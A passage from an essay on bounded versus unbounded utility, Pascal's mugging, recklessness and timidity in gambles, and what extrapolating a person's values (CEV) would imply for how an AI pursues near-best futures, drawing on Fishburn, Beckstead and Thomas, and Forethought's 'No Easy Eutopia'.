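A better reply is that larger promises deserve less belief. If Pascal's probability always falls faster than the reward grows, the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. But the probability would have to fall extremely fast, since a few symbols can name a number with more digits than there are atoms in the known universe. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that it might, because very few people can be in a position to decide what happens to vast numbers of others, so anyone who claims to be is probably wrong. Yudkowsky objected that a person who reasoned like this would have to reject any theory that gave us such influence, even with overwhelming evidence for it. Hanson's reason also seems weaker when the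 mugger offers to lengthen Pascal's own life.

An upper bound on utility stops the mugger more directly. Suppose losing the wallet would lower Pascal's utility by a millionth of the difference between the utility he now expects and the upper bound. He should then refuse if he thinks the mugger has less than a one-in-a-million chance of delivering, whatever the mugger promises.

An upper bound protects a person only against promises. In one of Yudkowsky's versions, the mugger threatens to simulate and kill an enormous number of people unless he gets five dollars. Resisting that threat also requires a lower bound, which is harder to accept because, as Beckstead and Thomas note, additional years of bad life don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

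### Which axioms force a bound

In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory, people choose between gambles with finitely many outcomes, and the axioms don't require utility to be bounded. Suppose Fred's utility is the number of good years he lives, and he ranks these gambles by their expected number of good years. Each gamble has a finite expectation, however long the longest life in it. His ranking is complete and transitive and satisfies the theory's other conditions, even though his utility is unbounded.

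In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a more ambitious theory, which derives a person's probabilities as well as his utilities from his preferences. It covers all acts, meaning every way of assigning outcomes to states of the world, including those with infinitely many outcomes. *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (Fishburn 1970) shows that Savage's first six axioms imply that preferences among acts with finitely many outcomes follow expected utility. The seventh axiom extends this result to all acts, and with it Fishburn proves that utility must be bounded. Roughly, the seventh axiom requires that if Fred thinks one act is at least as good as every outcome another act might produce, he must also think it is at least as good as the other act.

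The proof uses a St Petersburg game, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads. Suppose again that Fred's utility is his number of years. Let game *f* pay 2ⁿ years if the first heads comes on toss *n*, and let game *g* be the same except that it pays three years instead of two if the first toss lands heads.

Game *f* is better than any fixed number of years. If the host reduced every prize above 2ᵏ years to 2ᵏ, the game would have finitely many outcomes and be worth *k* + 1 years. For every *k*, *f* is at least as good as this reduced game.

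So *f* is better than every outcome of *g*, and by the seventh axiom it is at least as good as *g*.

By the same reasoning, *g* is at least as good as *f*. Fred must therefore find them equally good.

But *g* pays more than *f* half the time and never pays less, so Savage's other axioms require Fred to prefer *g*.

The contradiction shows that Fred cannot have unbounded utility and satisfy all seven axioms. A similar argument, with the signs reversed, rules out utility that is unbounded below. Fishburn also gives a related result in which the probabilities are known from the start. The first *n* prizes of the St Petersburg game would alone contribute at least *n* to the game's utility, for every *n*, so no number is large enough to be its utility.

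These results depend on asking Fred to rank an enormous range of gambles. Fishburn's later paper, *Unbounded Expected Utility* (1975), gives axioms that allow some gambles with infinitely many outcomes but do not force utility to be bounded, because every gamble they cover has a finite expected utility. A forum post, *Utility need not be bounded*, proposes changing Savage's axioms to similar effect. The changed axioms admit the St Petersburg game as a "second-class" gamble, but exclude a version in which alternate prizes are losses.

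Whether Fred should be able to rank every gamble is a matter of judgment. An AI that considers infinitely many hypotheses about the size or age of the universe may be unable to ignore gambles with infinitely many outcomes. But needing a rule for such gambles does not imply that Fred's values are bounded. If extrapolation left him with no upper bound on his utility, then by Savage's theorem he would have to give up one of the axioms, and he might prefer to give up the seventh.

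### The price of a bound

Suppose Fred's utility has an upper bound of 1, and the AI can either guarantee him a future with a utility of 0.99 or try a risky plan that leaves him with 0 if it fails. If the plan fails with probability *r*, its expected utility is at most 1 − *r*, so it can be better than the guarantee only if *r* is below 1 per cent, however great the prize. Fred would refuse a 2 per cent risk whether the prize was a life ten times as long or 10⁵⁰ times as long. With no bound, he would accept a risk of 99.9999 per cent if the prize was large enough.

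Beckstead and Thomas argue that every position on this question has an unattractive implication. In their example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only with probability 0.999. You accept, and you keep accepting as he offers more trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, your ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so you will almost certainly die that night.

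A person who takes every trade is "reckless" in Beckstead and Thomas's sense. She would give up any sure payoff for any positive probability, however tiny, of a large enough finite prize. A "timid" person at some point refuses a slightly smaller chance of a larger payoff, no matter how much larger the payoff is. The only other option is to deny transitivity and hold that each ticket is better than the one before but that the last is not better than the first.

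For someone who maximises expected utility, being timid about extra years means having bounded utility for them, and being reckless means having unbounded utility. Suppose that *y* years have a utility of *y*/(*y* + 1000) for Fred. He accepts the devil's first six offers and then stops, with a 99.4 per cent chance of a million years. A million years already has a utility of just over 0.999, so even a prize with the maximum utility of 1 would not make up for the next cut in probability. He would therefore turn down the seventh offer, whether it was ten million years or any larger number.

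An upper bound on utility has strange consequences. Suppose ten billion happy years would bring Fred very close to the bound. One coin toss gives him ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives him 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the extra second lowers his utility by more than the extra years raise it, he must choose the first gamble. Both gambles have ordinary odds, and Beckstead and Thomas find this degree of caution implausible.

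Their objection is stronger when the payoff is other people's lives. Suppose a machine has a 10 per cent chance of saving a thousand people. An engineer redesigns it so that, when it works, it saves ten thousand people 99 per cent of the time and 999 people the rest of the time. This looks like a clear improvement. Each further redesign multiplies the larger number by ten and subtracts one from the smaller. After a thousand redesigns, the machine has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid person may have to say that the original machine was at least as good, and therefore reject at least one of the redesigns.

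A bound also makes choices depend on things nobody can affect. Suppose Fred's utility includes the happiness of everyone who ever lives. If wonderful civilisations once flourished in distant galaxies, he may be so close to his bound that helping his neighbours adds almost nothing. He might even do better with a plan that helps a few people only if those civilisations never existed than with one that helps all his neighbours only if they did. Say he is 99 per cent sure that they existed, and that helping all his neighbours would then add 0.0001 to his utility. If they never existed, helping just three neighbours would add 0.02. The first plan has an expected gain of about 0.0001, and the second has an expected gain of 0.0002. So a bound doesn't stop a person from betting on unlikely possibilities, although it was partly meant to.

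Recklessness also causes problems. If, for any tiny chance, some finite prize is large enough to make it worth taking, then the same chance of an infinitely long happy life is worth taking too. A reckless Fred would therefore give up any finite life for any chance of an endless one. He would also face the problem of the two identical games, and Beckstead and Thomas show that a version of that problem remains even if he doesn't maximise expected utility.

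Fred could try to avoid both positions by ignoring very small probabilities, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. Beckstead and Thomas point out that any outcome becomes improbable if described in enough detail. Ten happy years can happen in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability, and he can't ignore them all. A better version ignores only the very best and very worst outcomes. But if the cut-off is one in 100,000, he would still gamble on a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough prize, which is hardly less reckless.

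Every position here has serious problems, but a bound seems easier to accept for Fred's own life than for his concern for others. Many people would think it sane for him to refuse a 2 per cent risk of death, no matter how many extra years he could gain by taking it. It is much harder to accept that saving a stranger matters less because a great many strangers elsewhere are already doing well.

### What a finite mind can enjoy

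A human brain has finitely many parts and can plausibly be in only finitely many states that its owner could tell apart. If a life also has a limited length, there are only finitely many ways it could feel. If Fred cares only about how his life feels, his utility can take only finitely many values, so it has a maximum.

This argument gives a bound, but perhaps an astronomically high one. It also doesn't cover endless lives, since finitely many experiences can occur in infinitely many sequences. Bounding the utility of endless lives requires an assumption about repetition. Suppose the first time Fred hears a certain symphony adds 1 to his utility, the second adds ½, the third ¼, and so on. The total can never exceed 2, however often he hears it. If the same holds for each of finitely many experiences, and his utility is their sum, it is bounded.

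But utility can grow without limit even if each repetition adds less than the last. If the *n*th hearing adds 1/*n*, the total is about 7.5 after a thousand hearings and 14.4 after a million, and it has no upper limit. People tend to perceive light, sound and weight roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their physical intensity, and Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper on priorities for the long-term future, cites some evidence that pleasant feelings follow a similar rule. A logarithmic rule wouldn't set an upper limit either, because a logarithm grows slowly but without bound.

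People's attitudes to gambles seem to favor a fairly low bound. In straw polls, Forethought found that people were generally unwilling to accept a 50 per cent chance of death in exchange for a 50 per cent chance of an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. If they maximise expected utility, and death counts as 0, then such a life has at most twice the utility of the life they otherwise expect. The paper also describes a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of the reader's life and a gamble with a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten years that are neither good nor bad. Someone who prefers the certain ten years values the best possible experience at no more than a thousand times the best they have known.

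These answers may reflect fear of death or a failure of imagination. Forethought notes that evolution didn't design people for happiness, so other kinds of minds might experience much higher peaks. Some people already report very high ones. Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss before his epileptic fits were worth ten years of life. Such reports suggest that the upper bound on a good experience is higher than most people suppose, but not that there is no bound.

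### Boredom and growth

Beckstead and Thomas cite the philosopher Bernard Williams for the view that additional years of happy life have bounded value, though they are skeptical of it. In a 1973 essay, Williams discussed Elina Makropulos, a character from a play by Karel Čapek. She has taken an elixir of life and has been 42 for three hundred years. She is bored, cold and indifferent to everything, so she refuses another dose and dies. Williams thought her boredom was inevitable if her character stayed the same, because everything that could happen to her and matter to her would eventually have happened already. If her character kept changing, new things could interest her, but it is not clear why the woman she is now should want that later life for herself.

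If Williams is right, Fred would eventually reach a point where he wanted no more years of life. But people don't tire of everything they repeat. Someone can enjoy breakfast or the company of an old friend for decades without needing either to change, and forgetting makes some old pleasures new again. Williams's example of a bored woman of three hundred also comes from a play, so it can illustrate the danger but can't show how likely it is.

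A powerful AI could remove Fred's capacity for boredom. Yudkowsky considered this kind of change in his 2008 and 2009 essays on Fun Theory, which are about what would make a very long life worth living. He discusses a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who alters his own mind to love carving table legs, and carves well over a hundred thousand. Yudkowsky finds this sad. He thinks boredom is one of the human values worth keeping, and that the novelty people need has to teach them something.

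His alternative is for people to become more intelligent as they live longer. A more intelligent person gets bored sooner, but can also take on challenges she couldn't have understood before. This answers the argument from a finite mind, which depends on the mind staying the same size. But growth doesn't guarantee unbounded utility, because the gains from each increase in size might shrink, as they do for the EverBetter Wine under its bounded formula.

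Williams's worry about a changing character also applies to growth. If Fred grew into something like Carlsmith's galactic Joe, that could be a splendid future for him by his own values, or only a splendid future for someone else. In the second case, he would eventually have no prudential reason to want more growth, even if the larger mind never stopped finding new pleasures.

### Caring about more than one's own life

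The arguments from finite minds and boredom apply to what Fred can experience, but people also care about things they will never experience. Fred may want a stranger to recover from an illness, although he will never hear whether she did. A finite brain can hold a wish with no upper limit, because a short rule can express it. An example is "the more people who live well, the better", which doesn't set a number at which more people stop mattering.

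Forethought discusses a common way to model this, in which a person's utility is the sum of two parts. One part comes from goods for himself and rises ever more slowly. The other comes from moral goods and rises roughly in proportion to what he spends on them. For example, suppose Fred spends *x* units of resources on himself and *y* on others, and his utility is

1 − 1/(1 + *x*) + *y*/1000.

The part of his utility that concerns himself can never exceed 1. With ten units of resources, he spends them all on himself, because each unit adds more to his utility that way than if he gave it to others. Beyond about 31 units, giving adds more, so with a million units he spends about 31 on himself and gives the rest to others. His utility is then about 1,001, and it would keep rising with more resources. Even a weak concern for others makes his total utility unbounded if that concern never diminishes.

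Self-interest may be unlimited too. Forethought mentions people who want to live as long as possible, or who would collect cosmic resources the way others collect stamps. Concern for others can be limited. If Fred only wants his family and friends to flourish, an AI could satisfy that wish completely. Many people feel little difference between a disaster that kills a million people and one that kills ten million, so their current concern may level off. Extrapolation would have to determine whether it should.

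### What extrapolation might do to a bound

Fred's present choices may not show whether his utility has an upper bound. Suppose his utility for *y* years of life is *B*(1 − *e*^(−*y*/*B*)), where *B* is a million. This has an upper bound of a million, but for a life of 80 years it differs from a plain count of years by only about one day. Nobody could detect that difference by watching what Fred chooses, since his ordinary decisions never involve lives of millions of years. The AI would have to look in his mind for a view about such lives, and he may not have formed one yet.

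The unit of Fred's utility is arbitrary, but we can compare his bound before and after extrapolation by setting death at 0 and his expected life without the AI at 1 in both cases. A bound of 2 means he would never accept less than an even chance of surviving, whatever the reward. With a bound of 1,000, he might accept one chance in 999 of surviving if the reward was good enough. If he has no bound, he would accept any positive chance of surviving if the reward was good enough.

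The "knew more" condition would probably raise a low bound. If Fred refuses the even chance because he can't imagine anything much better than his present life, learning what better lives are like could change his mind. But learning that very long lives are as dull as Williams feared could lower the bound. And if he refuses simply because he doesn't want to gamble with his life, more information about the prize may not change his answer.

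"Thought faster" could remove the bound on Fred's concern for others. He may feel that a second billion people matter less than the first, then reflect that each of them cares about her own life as much as anyone in the first billion does. If he decides that his feelings were failing to increase with the number of people, he will want his concern to grow in proportion to that number. "Were more the people we wished we were" could have the same effect on someone who wishes he were more generous. It is hard to see an equally natural line of thought that would lead him to care less about each person just because there were more of them.

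But Fred would also see on reflection that unlimited concern requires him to sacrifice a good future for everyone he knows in exchange for a tiny chance of helping an enormous number of strangers. He might decide that this was a mistake, and still believe that every additional happy life is as good as the last. Beckstead and Thomas explain that value can be unbounded while the utility that governs a person's gambles is bounded, if he is sufficiently averse to risk. In that case, Fred's utility would be bounded because he was unwilling to risk so much for the strangers, rather than because their lives mattered less to him.

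The result could depend on the order in which Fred thinks about the devil's trades. If he considers them one by one, each looks like an obvious gain, and he may conclude that he should be reckless. If he first compares a year of life with a ticket that almost certainly does nothing, he may decide that he should be timid and look for the trade to refuse. A well-informed Fred would see that he cannot keep all his judgments about the tickets, but his values may not determine which one he should give up. Two faithful extrapolations could then produce the same ranking of every possible future and still differ on whether his utility has an upper bound.

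## Limited resources and how many futures come close to the best

Extrapolation might not settle whether Fred's utility has an upper bound, but his AI would have limited matter, energy and time. This limits the utility it can give him, even if his utility function is unbounded. For example, suppose his utility is the number of good years he lives, and the AI can give him at most a trillion. The best future it can achieve then has a trillion good years, though he would prefer one with more.

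A ceiling like this stops the endless improvements in the wine puzzle, but unlike satiation, it gives no reason to expect several best futures. It also depends on circumstances. If the AI found that it could reach a second galaxy, a Fred who counts years could become better off, but a satiated Fred could not.

### What an AI could reach

Sandberg and Manheim argue in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (2021) that the value anyone's decisions can affect is finite, unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, and distant galaxies are receding too fast for anything leaving Earth to reach them. The observable universe has a radius of about 46.5 billion light years, but anything leaving now can reach only matter within about 14.5 billion light years, and that region is shrinking.

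Time is probably limited too. On current theories, ordinary matter eventually decays and black holes evaporate, leaving isolated particles. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1979 that a civilisation could do an unlimited amount of thinking with limited energy by hibernating for longer and longer periods. This requires the universe to keep getting colder, but accelerating expansion produces faint radiation that stops the temperature from falling below a certain level. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, by the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, concludes that eternal life made of matter is implausible in any universe, though it leaves open that strong gravity might let life or information escape into a new one.

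Physics also seems to limit how much information can fit into a region of a given size and energy. Sandberg and Manheim put the limit for the reachable universe at 8.3 × 10¹²¹ bits. If that is right, the reachable universe has a finite number of distinguishable states, so Fred has at least one best future if his ranking is complete.

These limits would affect economic growth surprisingly soon. At 2 per cent a year, the world economy would be 10⁸⁶⁰ times its present size in 100,000 years, but by then nothing from Earth could have got much further than the other side of the Milky Way. Sandberg and Manheim imagine turning all the galaxy's mass into people at once, each producing a million dollars of value a year. Even that would be an average return of only 0.08 per cent a year relative to the present value of all human production. In the longer run, the volume within reach grows at most with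 the cube of time, so growth at any fixed percentage must eventually stop.

Someone might object that even a finite universe could contain infinite value, because people regard some things as infinitely better than others. For example, Fred might refuse to give up a year of life for any number of songs. Sandberg and Manheim reply that if the universe can hold at most *M* of anything, we can give each song a value of 1 and each year a value of *M* + 1. One year then outweighs all the songs there could ever be, and every number is finite. Even the consumer who uses a second good only to break ties would have a utility function in a universe like this. (If a third good mattered more than both, each unit of it would need a value of at least (*M* + 1)². The formula in the paper uses *M*² + 1, which is slightly too small, but this doesn't affect the argument.)

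Gambles are more difficult, because Fred might also refuse to trade any chance of an extra year, however tiny, for any number of songs. Sandberg and Manheim discuss a man called Robert who turns down a certain dollar for a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of a hundred billion dollars. If he believed those odds, bank statements, newspaper reports and the word of everyone he knows could not convince him that he had won. They argue that a probability is irrelevant to decisions if no possible evidence could overcome it. Since the universe can supply only a finite amount of evidence, they conclude that there is a smallest relevant probability. It's not clear why Robert has to be convinced, though. Fred can want a stranger to recover without ever finding out whether she did, and he could also want something that he would never believe had happened.

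The physics could also be wrong. In *the upper limit of value*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter put the chance that physics is mistaken about finitude at more than 0.1 per cent. For someone with unbounded values, any chance of infinite value makes the expected value infinite, and 0.1 per cent is hardly small enough to ignore. Sandberg and Manheim concede that their argument doesn't rule this out. So if Fred's utility is unbounded, limited resources don't protect him from remote possibilities the way an upper bound on his utility would.

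### Measuring distance from the best

If Fred's AI falls a little short of his best future, how much he loses depends on how many other futures are nearly as good. *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, examines a similar question about civilisation. They consider whether humanity, if it survived, would be likely to reach a near-best future, which they call "eutopia".

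They measure value by gambles, the same way Fred's choice between Y and a gamble on X or Z fixed the utility of Y, but they set extinction at 0 and a best feasible future at 1. For example, a future has a value of 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between those two. A near-best future has a value above 0.9, and a "mostly-great" future has a value above 0.5.

Their "best feasible future" differs slightly from a strictly best future. It is any future at least as good as the one at the 99.99th percentile of a well-informed forecast, so the chance of exceeding that threshold is only one in ten thousand. This benchmark has the advantage of existing even if there is always a better possible future.

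The thresholds are more demanding than they sound. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and almost completely free, war has ended, and nature on Earth has recovered. They conclude that this future is not mostly great on most plausible moral views. Accepting such a view means preferring a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction to the utopia. Few people would want that coin toss, so Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious. They call a view "fussy" if it counts very few likely futures as mostly great (less than 1 per cent, say), and "easygoing" if it counts many. Likely futures are those that could come about if people try no more seriously than they do today to bring about the very best outcomes.

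### When one flaw spoils the rest

One reason a wonderful future might fall far short of the best is that its good qualities could multiply rather than add up. For example, a future in which people live in bliss without knowledge or friendship would be close to ideal if only pleasant experience mattered, but would lack most of the possible value if knowledge and friendship were essential. A future could also go wrong in how it treats digital minds or how many people it contains, and its inhabitants might not notice the problem.

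Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5. With five factors, the expected value of the future is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Three futures in four score below 0.034, while the future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. One very low factor makes the product low even when the others are high. For example, six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02.

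The essay uses the 99.9th percentile here, although it defines a best feasible future by the 99.99th. With the 99.99th percentile, the model's benchmark would be about 0.64, and only about six futures in a thousand would be mostly great.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. If the factors always rose and fell together, the expected value would be one sixth, and about 13 per cent of futures would be mostly great. Some correlation is likely, since a society that thinks carefully about one moral question will probably think carefully about others.

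The multiplication is plausible for an individual life. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a man for whom everything is going well except for chronic pain or severe depression. His life may be much closer to the average than to the best lives of his time. Fred's AI would therefore have to get nearly everything right, but unlike the society in the model, it would be trying to.

### Values that grow in proportion to resources

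The more systematic argument in *No Easy Eutopia* starts with what the paper calls linear views, which set no upper bound on value and on which twice the resources can produce twice the value. The paper puts the number of galaxies within reach at 20 billion. If the rest would otherwise go to waste, even an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve a 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future. On these views, a near-best future has to use at least 90 per cent of the resources within reach.

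It must also use those resources well. On a linear view, some arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats that arrangement as often as possible. The arrangement might be as large as a planet with a long history, or as small as a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that several arrangements could be exactly equally efficient, but think this unlikely. If they are right, Fred would have only one kind of best future if his values were linear, as the LessWrong commenter guessed. If two arrangements did tie, he would have many kinds, because any mixture would be just as good.

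Fewer futures come close to the best when the best arrangement of resources is much better than the alternatives. If the best arrangement yields 10 units of value per unit of resources and everything else yields 6, any future that uses all the resources is mostly great. If everything else yields only 1, at least 44 per cent of the resources must go to the best arrangement for a mostly-great future, and at least 89 per cent for a near-best one. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the gap to be large. They point out that wealth, city sizes and scientific citations all have a few values far above the rest, and they cite a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

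Forethought's later paper, *Beyond Existential Risk*, is more cautious about this. Almost every possible way to arrange matter is worthless, but the likely ways need not be. In its example, hardly any arrangement of matter is a working car, but General Motors makes cars. Forethought is agnostic about whether the best uses of resources are more than a thousand times as good as the average of the other likely ones. *No Easy Eutopia* needs only the much weaker claim that few likely uses are at least half as efficient as the best. The surveys and anecdotes are still weak evidence for that claim, because they compare human experiences with one another, and we can infer very little from them about what resources could produce in the future.

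Linear values could also have diminishing returns in practice. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) considers a civilisation that tries to maximise its chance of creating infinite value. It would try the most promising methods first, so additional resources would help less and less. But it would still be aiming at something very specific, and a future that pursued anything else would fall far short.

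Moorhouse and MacAskill largely set aside values that grow without limit but ever more slowly, on the grounds that these are less plausible and fussier than bounded values. This leaves a gap when the argument is applied to one person, whose values could easily be like this. Suppose Fred's utility is the logarithm of one plus the number of stars that the AI puts to good use, and that the AI can reach 10²² stars, the essay's estimate. Using one star in a hundred would be enough for a near-best future, and 10¹¹ stars, fewer than the average galaxy has in these estimates, for a mostly-great one. Fred would be very easygoing about scale, even though more stars would always be better for him and his utility would have no upper bound.

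### Bounded value

*Beyond Existential Risk* gives a formula for a bounded version of total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most wellbeing in total. The value of an outcome *o* is

*V*(*o*) = *f*(*v*₁(*o*) + *v*₂(*o*) + … + *v*ₙ(*o*)).

Here *v*ᵢ(*o*) is the wellbeing of individual *i* in that outcome, or 0 if the individual never exists, and *f* is an increasing function with an upper bound. Forethought suggests the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which rises steeply from 0, then levels off toward 1.

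Since *f* always increases, this view ranks outcomes the same way as ordinary total utilitarianism, so the same futures are best. But far more futures can be near-best. If we measure wellbeing in common-sense utopias and use tanh, one utopia has a value of 0.76, and about one and a half have 0.9. With 10²² stars to settle, a civilisation could waste almost all of them and still have a near-best future. Without the bound, one utopia around one star would have only about one part in 10²² of the available value.

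This calculation counts only the wellbeing that humanity creates, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is more natural to bound the value of the whole universe, which may contain a great deal of life elsewhere. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) cites an estimate that the universe is, with 99 per cent confidence, at least 7.7 times as large as the observable part, and says that no cosmologist seems to have proposed an upper limit on its size. If there are many other civilisations, humanity can change the total value only slightly. A smooth curve is nearly straight over such a small range, so Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the view is linear in practice, and therefore fussy.

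Whether this follows depends on the curve. Suppose the other civilisations are worth a million common-sense utopias. If *f*(*w*) = *w*/(1 + *w*), where *w* is total wellbeing measured in those utopias, a thousand more utopias would add about 999 times as much value as one more, so the view is almost linear. But if *f* is tanh, one more utopia would add about 86 per cent as much value as a thousand more. Both gains are extremely small, but the method of gambles against extinction compares only their relative sizes. A section of a curve is nearly straight only if its slope changes little from one end to the other, and the slope of tanh falls by about the same proportion with each additional utopia, however many there are already. A view that bounds the value of the whole universe can therefore be easygoing too, if value approaches the bound quickly enough.

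A bound on the difference that humanity makes to the universe avoids the problem of other civilisations, but has a strange consequence. Suppose other civilisations are equally likely to be worth 0 or 10. Plan A adds 5 in either case, for a total of 5 or 15. Plan B adds 16 if they are worth 0 and subtracts 4 if they are worth 10, for a total of 16 or 6. Each plan has an even chance of a good total and a bad one, and both totals are higher under plan B. But someone who counts humanity's contribution only up to 5 would prefer plan A. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this a serious fault in a view about what makes the universe better. It is less of a fault in Fred's concern for his own life, since he never claimed that his life should go well for the sake of the universe's total.

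### Counting goods and bads

A view with a low bound on humanity's contribution might seem bound to be easygoing, but that depends on how it treats bad things. Let *g* be the amount of good in a future, *b* the amount of bad, and *v* a function that levels off as its input grows. One can apply *v* to the goods and bads separately and add the results, or subtract the bads from the goods first:

Separately: *v*(*g*) + *v*(−*b*)

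Jointly: *v*(*g* − *b*)

MacAskill compares a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to one with 5 units of good and no bad. Suppose *v*(*x*) is *x*/(1 + |*x*|), which treats goods and bads symmetrically. The mixed future then scores about 0.41 if its goods and bads are counted separately and 0.9 if they are counted jointly. The future with no bad scores about 0.83 either way, so it ranks higher only when goods and bads are counted separately.

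Under separate counting, even a minute proportion of bad things greatly reduces a future's value. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star gets at least halfway to the upper bound, and the same amount of bad gets equally far towards the lower bound. A civilisation then fills all 10²² stars, but one part in 10²² of what it creates is bad. That share of the world's present wealth, which Moorhouse and MacAskill put at 400 trillion dollars, would be about four millionths of a cent, but here it is a whole star system's worth of bad. If the bounds are 1 and −1, the goods contribute at most 1 and the bads subtract at least 0.5, so the future loses at least half of its possible value.

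This result depends on counting the total amount of bad rather than its share of the whole. Someone who cared about the proportion of bad lives would give almost no weight to one bad life in 10²². But on that view, adding happy people elsewhere would make the same suffering matter less, which many people would find hard to accept.

Joint counting makes a mostly great future much easier to reach, but it can be oddly sensitive to small changes. A future with a million galaxies of misery and just enough galaxies of happiness to cancel them out is, in total, as good as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make that future mostly great.

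Another difficulty is that there may be no limit to how bad suffering can be. Forethought imagines a solar system full of beings in agony, and a technology that might prevent this but would otherwise create ten times as much agony. If ten times as much agony is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only when its chance of success is above 90 per cent, and the same reasoning applies however much agony there was to begin with. But if value has a low upper bound and no lower bound, the worst feasible future is more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. A chance of slightly more than one in 10²² of that future would then make human survival bad in expectation.

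Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the only clearly easygoing views are those that put a low bound on humanity's contribution and count goods and bads jointly, and that these views are not very plausible. That conclusion seems too strong, given the examples of tanh and the logarithm. They also leave out views on which some futures can't be compared, and acknowledge that this is a substantive assumption.

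### From civilisation to one person

These are moral views about civilisation, but MacAskill says that readers who don't believe in objective moral truths can replace the "correct" moral view with the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. Those preferences are close to what CEV extrapolates for one person. However, they might not be plausible as a moral view, and they might not concern civilisation at all.

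Fred had both self-interested and moral aims when he spent *x* units of resources on himself and *y* on others, with a utility of 1 − 1/(1 + *x*) + *y*/1000. Forethought calls utility of this form quasilinear:

*U* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*),

where the self-interested part *f* levels off and the moral part *g* is roughly linear.

With ten units of resources, the AI could waste more than half of them and still give him a near-best future, because he needs only 4.5 units for himself. With a million units, the AI would have to use about 900,000 of them for others to give him a near-best future. If it gave him everything he could want for himself but did nothing for others, he would get about a thousandth of the available utility. His values are the same in both cases, but he is much fussier about how the AI uses resources when they are plentiful.

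This depends on the size of his moral concern multiplied by the resources available. If each unit spent on others added only a billionth to his utility, a million units would add a thousandth in total, and a good life for himself would still be nearly all that mattered. With 10²² units, even that concern would outweigh everything he wants for himself. A person whose concern for others also levels off, or who has none, need not become fussy at all. Neither need a person whose strongest wish is to be richer than everyone else, since Forethought points out that this wish disappears once he is the richest person in existence. (Serving many people who all have that wish is another matter.)

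Counting goods and bads jointly also seems more reasonable within one life than across many. If Fred lives a trillion years and a hundred of them are miserable, the same man has both the misery and the happiness, and may well think the trade worthwhile. But suppose a hundred good years would get him halfway to his bound. If he counted bads separately and symmetrically, the hundred miserable years would subtract half of the most that his good years could ever add, although they are only one part in ten billion of his life. Between strangers, one person's happiness doesn't compensate another for her suffering, so separate counting has more appeal. Fred could accept his own hardships and still regard a future as badly flawed because a few people suffer terribly in it.

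*No Easy Eutopia* assumes that nobody is making a serious effort to bring about the very best outcomes, but Fred's AI would exist to bring about what is best by his values. A narrow target therefore makes the AI's mistakes about his values more harmful, but doesn't make the AI unlikely to succeed. If his moral concern is linear and the AI uses resources only half as efficiently as possible by his standards, he loses about half of the available utility. If his concern satiates, the AI can make the same mistake and compensate by using more resources.

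### When the bound itself is in doubt

Extrapolations might differ on whether Fred's utility has an upper bound, and then they could also differ on which risks to take. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options for humanity under different moral views. The cautious option gives a 5 per cent chance of eutopia, a 90 per cent chance of a common-sense utopia and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The ambitious one gives a 70 per cent chance of eutopia, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia.

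On a scale where eutopia is 1, extinction is 0 and dystopia is −1, Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustration gives a common-sense utopia a value of 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on a view with both an upper and a lower bound. An unbounded Fred then gives the cautious option an expected value of about 0.05 and the ambitious one 0.6. A bounded Fred gives them 0.77 and 0.6, so he prefers caution. If the AI averages the two Freds' values, the ambitious option wins by 0.6 to 0.41. But it was arbitrary to set both Freds' scales to run from extinction at 0 to eutopia at 1. If the AI treated the difference between those two outcomes as more than about 3.2 times as important for the bounded Fred, the cautious option would win.

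Moorhouse and MacAskill object to fixing the scales by the best feasible future. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the universe within reach was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. This method would then have required giving the unbounded view less than a billionth of its former weight in choices of a fixed size, only because the best feasible future had become so much better. Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer methods that give the unbounded view more weight, which would favor the ambitious option here. Their argument is a good reason for the AI not to let the size of the universe decide how much each version of Fred counts. But each version's preferences fix only his own scale, so they don't determine how many units of one version's utility are worth a unit of the other's.

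## Satisficing and optimising

The LessWrong commenter who guessed that each person has only one optimal future also said that CEV should aim for it rather than for a "satisficing" one. In 2004, Yudkowsky had guessed that people would want their extrapolated wishes to make an AI satisfice rather than maximise. The AI would give humanity "emergency first aid" but would not do humanity's work or decide its future. How far he and the commenter disagree depends on what "satisficing" means, and the word has been used for two rather different things.

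### Good enough as a way to search

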